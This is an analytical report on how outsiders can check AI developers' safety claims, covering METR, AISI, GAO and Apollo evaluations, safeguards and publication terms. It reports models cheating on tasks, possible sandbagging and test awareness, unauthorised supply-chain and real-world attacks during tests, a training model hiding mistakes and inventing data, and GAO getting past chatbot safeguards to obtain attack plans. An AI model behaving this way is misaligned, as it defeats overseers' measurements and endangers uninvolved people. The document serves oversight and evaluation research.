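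Some gaps affected how dangerous the models looked. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a practical virology test that asked for one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which made the test, later used a harder version that asked for all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have known about it. But readers who relied on the equal scores would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

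The study doesn't show that anyone hid these details to mislead readers. The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and publishing some details could help attackers or competitors. The researchers helped write the standard they applied. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. Their impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed, and three reports from early 2025 can't show what developers publish now.

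System cards describe the safeguards on the models that customers use, but developers often run models internally without those safeguards. This separate omission became more serious in 2026. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters in September that published tests "maybe have not been representative" of where models had been used. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan linked missing safeguards to some of the recent incidents but did not name any.

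OpenAI wrote that it had "intentionally not enabled" its usual safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models also ran without theirs. This was sensible, because testers have to remove the filters to find out the most a model can do. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had first reported. OpenAI likewise concluded that its production safeguards would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. An overseer who read a completely accurate description of the public safeguards would therefore have learned little about the danger from these tests.

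OpenAI has started to report more about internal models. In September it disclosed six further cases from unreleased models and training runs, and explained how it would report such cases in future. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) says that in one case, a model in training had added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. An overseer still can't tell what share of the known cases these six represent. The Attorney General's figure of more than 80 losses of control may refer to something different.

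### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to apply promised safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking. The group says the missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI answered that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had said this in the system card to clarify the framework's wording, which it admitted was ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had found no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way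 to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy differently. In the system card, it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached its High threshold for hacking, but it turned on the associated safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but in that case it decided that safeguards weren't necessary. This doesn't prove a violation, since a developer may reasonably be more cautious about one risk than another, but an overseer could fairly ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

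The complaint remains unproved. In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling is known. The state's November lawsuit is about the Hugging Face attack, so it isn't evidence for the Midas Project's claim.

### Who found the faults

| Case | Kind of fault | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's "no internet access" prompts | Error | Anthropic, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
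| Anthropic's July count and explanation | Error | Anthropic, partly while collecting files for METR |
| OpenAI's isolated agents | Error | OpenAI's staff and monitoring, while Hugging Face detected the attack separately |
| OpenAI's changing Astra scores | Probably error | A news outlet comparing saved copies |
| o3's FrontierMath score | Omission of the version | Epoch AI, by testing the released model |
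| Llama 4's LMArena score | Omission of the version | Users, then LMArena's ranking of the downloadable model |
| Chemical and biological test reports | Omission | Outside researchers with a checklist |
| Safeguards missing from internal tests | Omission | The developers, after their models attacked other companies |
| Anthropic's weakened pause promise | Out of date | Anyone comparing the two versions |
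| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | Disputed | A watchdog reading OpenAI's framework |

By this rough count, four of the faults were errors and four were omissions. A different choice of cases would change the balance, and because the list includes only known failures, it can't show how often developers' documents are wrong.

No regulator was the first to find any of these faults. Outsiders found the mismatched versions by testing the models, and found most of the gaps and changes by reading closely. The errors about isolation were mostly visible in the developers' own logs. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who are campaigning for a law that would license independent checkers, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the hacking incidents "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". This slightly overstates the point for OpenAI, since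 Hugging Face had already detected and announced the attack. The claim is better supported for Anthropic, because the two hacked organisations that it reached hadn't noticed the attacks.

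## What can tests by outsiders confirm?

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims by testing the model themselves. Epoch AI did this and found that the public version of o3 scored far lower in mathematics than OpenAI had announced. The developer doesn't control what outside testers observe, but it usually decides which version they test, for how long and on what terms. An overseer therefore needs to know how much of the test the developer determined.

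### What the developer still supplies

| Step | What the tester does | What the developer may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Sends tasks to the model | The version, the dates and the servers it runs on |
| Elicitation | Tries to get the model's best performance | Advice on what works, and free use of the model |
| Harness | Builds or chooses the software that runs the model | A setup guide, or the harness itself |
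| Scoring | Decides which attempts succeeded | The model's written reasoning, which helps the tester spot cheating |
| Publication | Writes up the result | Permission to publish conclusions that rely on confidential information |

The choice of harness and budget can change a result a lot. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It determines each task's length mostly by timing skilled people who are paid to do it. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own harness, but less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex harness. The comparison was rough because the two sets of tasks weren't identical.

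OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), and was still rising at the highest budget. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester stopped early.

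The terms of publication affect how much an overseer can infer from a favourable report. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but it tested OpenAI's models under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR understood informally that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and it says it didn't change its conclusions or tone. Even so, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight". An overseer can reasonably believe METR about the reports it published, but the same terms would let a developer suppress a less favourable one.

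Most of these difficulties disappear when anyone can download the model. METR tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### The assurance checklist

A tester can see what a model does, but not whether the developer trained it to hide something. So when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. METR redacted the checklist's specific wording from its report, so the public couldn't judge the questions. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

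METR published more about the answers when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI told METR that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
- it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

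METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true.

The measured time horizon is valid even if some of the assurances were false. METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk depends more on them, although METR also based it on past trends, other test scores and its own reading of the model's reasoning. In an invented example, the conclusion has a 95% chance of being right if the assurances are true and a 60% chance if they aren't. An overseer who is 90% sure of the assurances should then be about 92% sure of the conclusion, and one who is only 50% sure of them should be about 78% sure. The overseer's reasoning would be circular if it then cited METR's conclusion as support for the assurances.

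The same evaluation shows how much a tester relies on the developer to know what it is testing. METR had two weeks for the evaluation. OpenAI gave it an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November, and said on 11 November that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. It says the published results date from after the warning, except where it clearly refers to the early version. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the bug, but METR may well have missed it without being told.

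### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version, another version that METR calls "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR still couldn't produce a robust measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

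METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this method can underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and its estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

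Cheating had also affected METR's earlier results for OpenAI models, though much less.

| Model | Time horizon if cheating counts as success | Time horizon if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | About 3.8 hours | About 2.7 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | About 13 hours | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 270 hours | About 11.3 hours |

The scoring decision changed the estimate by a factor of 1.4 for the first model, about 2 for GPT-5.4, and more than 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But an overseer who receives a single figure for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol should ask how the tester scored cheating.

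METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent of OpenAI than a successful measurement by METR would have been.

METR also found the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it inside the company and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR argued that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. It added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it means that almost any amount of observed misbehaviour could be read as good news or bad. Before the next test, an overseer should therefore ask METR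 which result would count against the developer. METR says that ruling out hidden misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an embedded evaluator might have but a traditional test before release doesn't provide.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models.

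### A test that supported OpenAI's warning

Outside tests are better at confirming that a model can do something than that it can't, because a poor harness or a small budget can hide an ability but can't create one. In December 2026 AISI published a test that supported an alarming claim by OpenAI.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, as "Critical" for hacking, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. According to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, the rating means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. Outside evidence was useful because such a rating also advertises the model's abilities.

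AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for a model to find. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of its research section. AISI told them only the objective.

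Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly reliable on this network. But all 12 runs used the same network, so together they are only one piece of evidence about how the model would do on others.

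In some ways, the test was easier than a real attack. A setup error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. No person or AI was defending the network, AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the network was small. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. But AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or human help could improve the results.

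AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That seems fair as a conclusion about the models' ability, but the test doesn't show how often such a model would succeed against a well-defended company.

The security company Irregular found a similar improvement with different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Because Irregular wrote its own tasks, a mistake in AISI's network couldn't have caused its result.

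### A test without the developers' knowledge

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok undercover in spring 2026 because they were the most used chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid.

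All four chatbots produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November, says the agency's prompts triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and suspended accounts. GAO got past them with common techniques. It used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The information wasn't new, but GAO says the chatbots turned it into plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

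The developers couldn't choose which version of their product was tested, with what settings or when, and they couldn't brief the testers. GAO's investigators used the ordinary products with their safeguards on, much as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen drove its cars on ordinary roads. The result is therefore strong evidence against a claim that any of these products reliably refused to help plan such attacks at the time.

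The test is weaker evidence on other questions. GAO labelled the results A to D without saying which product was which. Since all four failed, readers know that each company's safeguards had a gap, but not which attack its product helped to plan. The test also can't be used to rank the products, because it tried only one scenario on each. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. For example, a novice whose account the company had suspended might have given up. Developers may also have improved their safeguards between spring and November.

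If GAO had found no fault, an overseer would have learned much less. A pass shows only that a particular tester found nothing with the time and methods it had. According to OpenAI, AISI's experts found a single approach that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had given them. A less skilled team with the same requests might have reported that the safeguards held.

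Covert tests can also check less than tests done with the developer's help. An undercover tester can't use unreleased models, read a model's raw reasoning, or switch off its safeguards to see what it can do without them. Ideally, an overseer would have both kinds of test.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models can often recognise a test, as Volkswagen's software did, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. They may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

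Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told that high scores might lead its developers to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised an alignment test. OpenAI accepts that this is a reason for caution. GPT-5.5 may have no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

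Evaluation awareness can remove most of the value of a pass. In the earlier made-up example, a sound safeguard passes with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.2, so a pass multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by 4.5. Suppose a test of the model's own behaviour has the same two probabilities for a safe and an unsafe model. If the unsafe model recognises the test half the time, and always behaves well when it does, its chance of passing rises to 0.6. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.5, slightly less than the developer's own reassurance did in the earlier example.

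Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise its tasks, so it used people and an AI monitor to examine 81 transcripts, and found no sign that the model had considered sandbagging. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Overseers rarely get such a direct estimate of how often a check misses what it is looking for. But artificial examples may be easier to catch than real ones, and the method works only if the model writes down its thinking. METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that training hadn't discouraged the model from doing so.

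Anthropic also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from the behavioural audit, compared with 36% for an earlier model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed. This is a good objection, because an overseer can't correct a result without knowing the direction and size of the bias. A tester could estimate both by making the same test more or less realistic and comparing the model's behaviour.

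Discounting bad behaviour in a test as heavily as good behaviour would be a mistake. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as good at "respecting task boundaries". On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which tamper with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models. One could reply that the model knew it was in a simulation and would have behaved better with real people.

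A real incident makes that reply less convincing. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

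### Whether the tested model is the one in use

An outside test shortly before release comes too late to show what happened during development. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A favourable report on the final version is therefore weak evidence of how earlier versions behaved inside the company.

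In evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similarly capable models 60 days before release, and projected the trend forward to a worst case of about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR's later figure for GPT-5.4, about 6 hours, was below that. But the projection excluded sudden breakthroughs and covered only what future models could do, not how OpenAI's staff would use them.

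The tested version can also differ from the one customers get, as it did with o3 and Llama 4. According to Constantin, AISI ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version OpenAI had not yet released. If the company keeps the tested version available, the tester can send the same varied questions to it and to the public product, and compare the answers. A large difference would show that something had changed, but a small one might take many questions to detect, and a change in rare, dangerous cases could go unnoticed.

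Cryptography offers a stronger check. The developer first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the billions of numbers that make up its model. Changing even one number would almost certainly change the hash, so the developer can't later pass off a different model as the same one. But the hash alone doesn't show that the company's servers used that model to answer a particular question. For that, the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof with the answer, a calculation that lets an outsider verify that the answer came from the model with the published hash, without learning the model's contents.

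Such proofs work but are slow. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up) in under 15 minutes. The most capable models are probably far larger, and they produce very long answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even at one second per token, proving those tokens one after another would take more than two years. An overseer could instead demand proofs for a few answers chosen at random after the test, which would make cheating risky.

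Secure chips offer a method that needs less computing power. They sign a statement about the software and model they are running. This adds little delay, but the overseer has to trust the chip's maker and whoever checks the software. Either method would need to cover the safeguards as well as the model, because a company could run the right model with a different filter or different instructions. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told it which version was final.

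### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to specify what kind of claim they are testing. To find the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness and budget. To compare models, they should keep the conditions fixed. To test safeguards, they should match the skill and resources of the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop.

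OpenAI also wants reports to explain how testers looked for five problems:

- cheating
- refusals that hide an ability
- questions the model has already seen or can look up
- broken tasks
- sandbagging.

If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the tester should describe the score as a lower bound. Where possible, reports should also give the expected cost of a success, because a model with a low success rate can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to retry. For example, if a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 and each attempt costs $50, a success would cost an attacker only about $1,000 on average.

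This is good advice, and it would have exposed several of the problems with METR's and AISI's results, though both organisations disclosed them anyway. A more debatable recommendation is OpenAI's request that testers run its models in Codex, at least as a baseline, because users are likely to rely on it. That makes sense as a minimum, but METR's rough comparison in 2025 suggests that Codex could understate what a model can do. If several laboratories used only Codex, their tests would also be less independent of each other.

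The playbook's list of what a report should contain leaves out who paid for the test, who chose the tester and who could block publication. It therefore doesn't address the complaint by Brundage and colleagues that developers can influence what outsiders examine and publish. OpenAI also leaves the question of how outsiders should test for misalignment to further work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Such an institution could refuse to run a test unless it had the right to publish its conclusions, a right METR didn't have when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

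## What does a reviewer inside the company add?

An outside tester can't see how a developer trained its model or what the developer cut from a risk report before publication. A reviewer with access to the company's records and staff can check some of this. Anthropic has given METR such access since 2025, when it shared the full pilot report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

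### Grading a report claim by claim

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It described eight ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the data used to train its successors, and argued that each added little risk. It also made four general claims about the model.

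METR divided Anthropic's case into 15 claims and judged each in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left gaps that it could easily have filled.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether Anthropic was suitably confident in it.
- **Agreement:** whether METR thought that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supported the claim.

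METR also graded the severity of each issue it found. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, while a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

METR found no critical issues and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It rated the information sufficient for all 14 claims it graded on this, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind 7 of the 15 claims. Anthropic had described its evidence clearly but often concluded too much from it. An overseer who checked only whether the report was clear and complete would have missed these problems with the reasoning.

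| Anthropic's general claim | Analytical rigour | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from that assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
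| Opus 4.6's limited hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR was uncertain about the third claim partly because it expected models to recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognising them affected the models' behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs, compared with 5 for the previous version, although METR had not used identical methods to detect cheating in the two models.

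METR agreed with the second claim, but this doubt weakens it too, because finding no such goals is weak evidence if the assessment could easily have missed them. METR also found that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to catastrophe relied on this assessment, so one fault in it could weaken all three.

### What the reviewers learned by asking

METR asked Anthropic for clarification on more than two dozen points. One concerned an automated scan of training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the report's information about the scan a significant issue. Anthropic then supplied more results and revealed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, and METR reduced the issue to minor.

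In another answer, Anthropic told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught faults in Anthropic's other experiments, much as an auditor who finds one error in a client's records is more likely to suspect others.

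Anthropic also changed its report after seeing METR's first draft, so METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR listed these issues, so readers can see how much the review improved Anthropic's report. Without such a list, an overseer might credit the developer for reasoning that the reviewer had corrected.

METR assessed what kind of material Anthropic had removed in its five redactions and how much, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements. METR thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It disagreed slightly with one label, and thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with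 little harm.

These tests apply to passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. Anthropic had also privately told METR things that were never in the report, and METR did not review whether the report should have included each of them. An overseer who reads that the redactions were reasonable still doesn't know whether the report left out something important.

### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

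In another section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, because the model couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for them to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

As METR pointed out, the survey could not have established that the risk was very low. Anthropic asked staff whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. Even if everyone had correctly chosen it, the chance could still have been 40%. Anthropic also told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and in one table it asked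 about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have encouraged reassuring answers.

Five people didn't choose the lowest answer. Three thought the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with these five, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its March review, METR repeated that all five had changed their answers. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". In its original review of this section, METR (2026) treated it as a significant issue that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and suggested reporting 15 negative answers and one person who had not answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to make the correction,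 and wrote an updated review without this issue.

One answer out of 16 hardly changes the estimate of risk. The case is more useful for showing how closely a reviewer has to check the evidence, because METR repeated the mistake the first time it examined the survey. Even in the second review, METR saw only summaries of the five follow-up conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It had its own test results, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without this outside evidence.

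An overseer in May could therefore reasonably believe that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk. But much of the reassuring evidence appeared only after Anthropic released the model, so it couldn't have justified the release. An overseer who noted only that METR "agreed" would mistake Anthropic's report for strong evidence, because METR's agreement depended on other sources.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

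In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace of this work. METR had access to the private version of the report, which was less definite on this point.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators from the private report's numbers. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

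The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so a simple fact-check would probably have passed it. But a reader could easily have pictured a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. If the company's uncertainty had been spread evenly around 1.97, the chance that the true factor was above 2 would have been almost 50%. Anthropic leaned towards a lower figure, so the chance was presumably smaller, but the company still called a factor above 2 plausible in private and left that possibility out of the public statement.

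Small differences like this matter when a figure is close to a threshold in a developer's safety framework. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Only someone with both versions could have made this comparison. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so it deserves some credit for letting METR publish the discrepancy.

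### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

The access developers give reviewers and the control they keep over publication have varied a lot. METR takes no payment from developers but accepts free tokens, which it uses to run their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the tokens mostly for data analysis in the assessment of Anthropic it published in November 2026.

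| Work | What reviewers could see | Could the company block publication or leave? | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of OpenAI models, 2025 | The models and OpenAI's written assurances | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR disclosed that it had removed some wording |
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Non-public material and answers to questions | Anthropic had a general veto | Anthropic could redact, and METR could say so |
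| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models and non-public information about their use | No approval right, but any company could leave silently before releasing its information | Companies could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR noted this only if it was highly relevant |
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 working days with the model | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off the final text | Covered by the same editing |
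| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Only the internal risk report | Anthropic had a veto | Anthropic could redact any part but removed nothing |
| METR's study of faster research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | METR controlled its conclusions | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say so and whether it mattered |
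| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Access close to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

METR was free to tell the public that the March and May reviews were under way, which made Anthropic's veto over them less of a problem. If a review had never appeared, people would have asked why. Companies' option to withdraw silently from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more worrying. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though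 it thought they couldn't have made these highly robust. If a fifth company had taken part and left after a bad result, the public wouldn't have known, so the four that stayed may not be typical.

Developers didn't loosen their control steadily over the year. In June, OpenAI still had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit its summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card. The following month's review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was fairly lightweight. They had started before Anthropic announced its deeper arrangement with METR, and they worked only from the risk report.

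Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives METR's team employee-like access and lets METR publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it.

Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

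OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four organisations are less likely than one to miss a problem, but only if their scopes overlap. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect what overseers believe about both.

### What readers gain when the best evidence is missing

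The November study shows that an inside reviewer can learn a lot, though little of it may reach the public. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. This estimate is a different measure from the factor of 2 in the August report, which compared research with and without AI.

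Inside access helped METR rule out one explanation for why Anthropic's models might have been improving faster, which was that the company was simply increasing its training compute more quickly. METR confidently rejected this after seeing the company's internal figures. Access also exposed METR to staff opinion, which could have misled it. In informal polls on Slack, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was sensible because someone can finish a task quickly and then wait days for an experiment to run.

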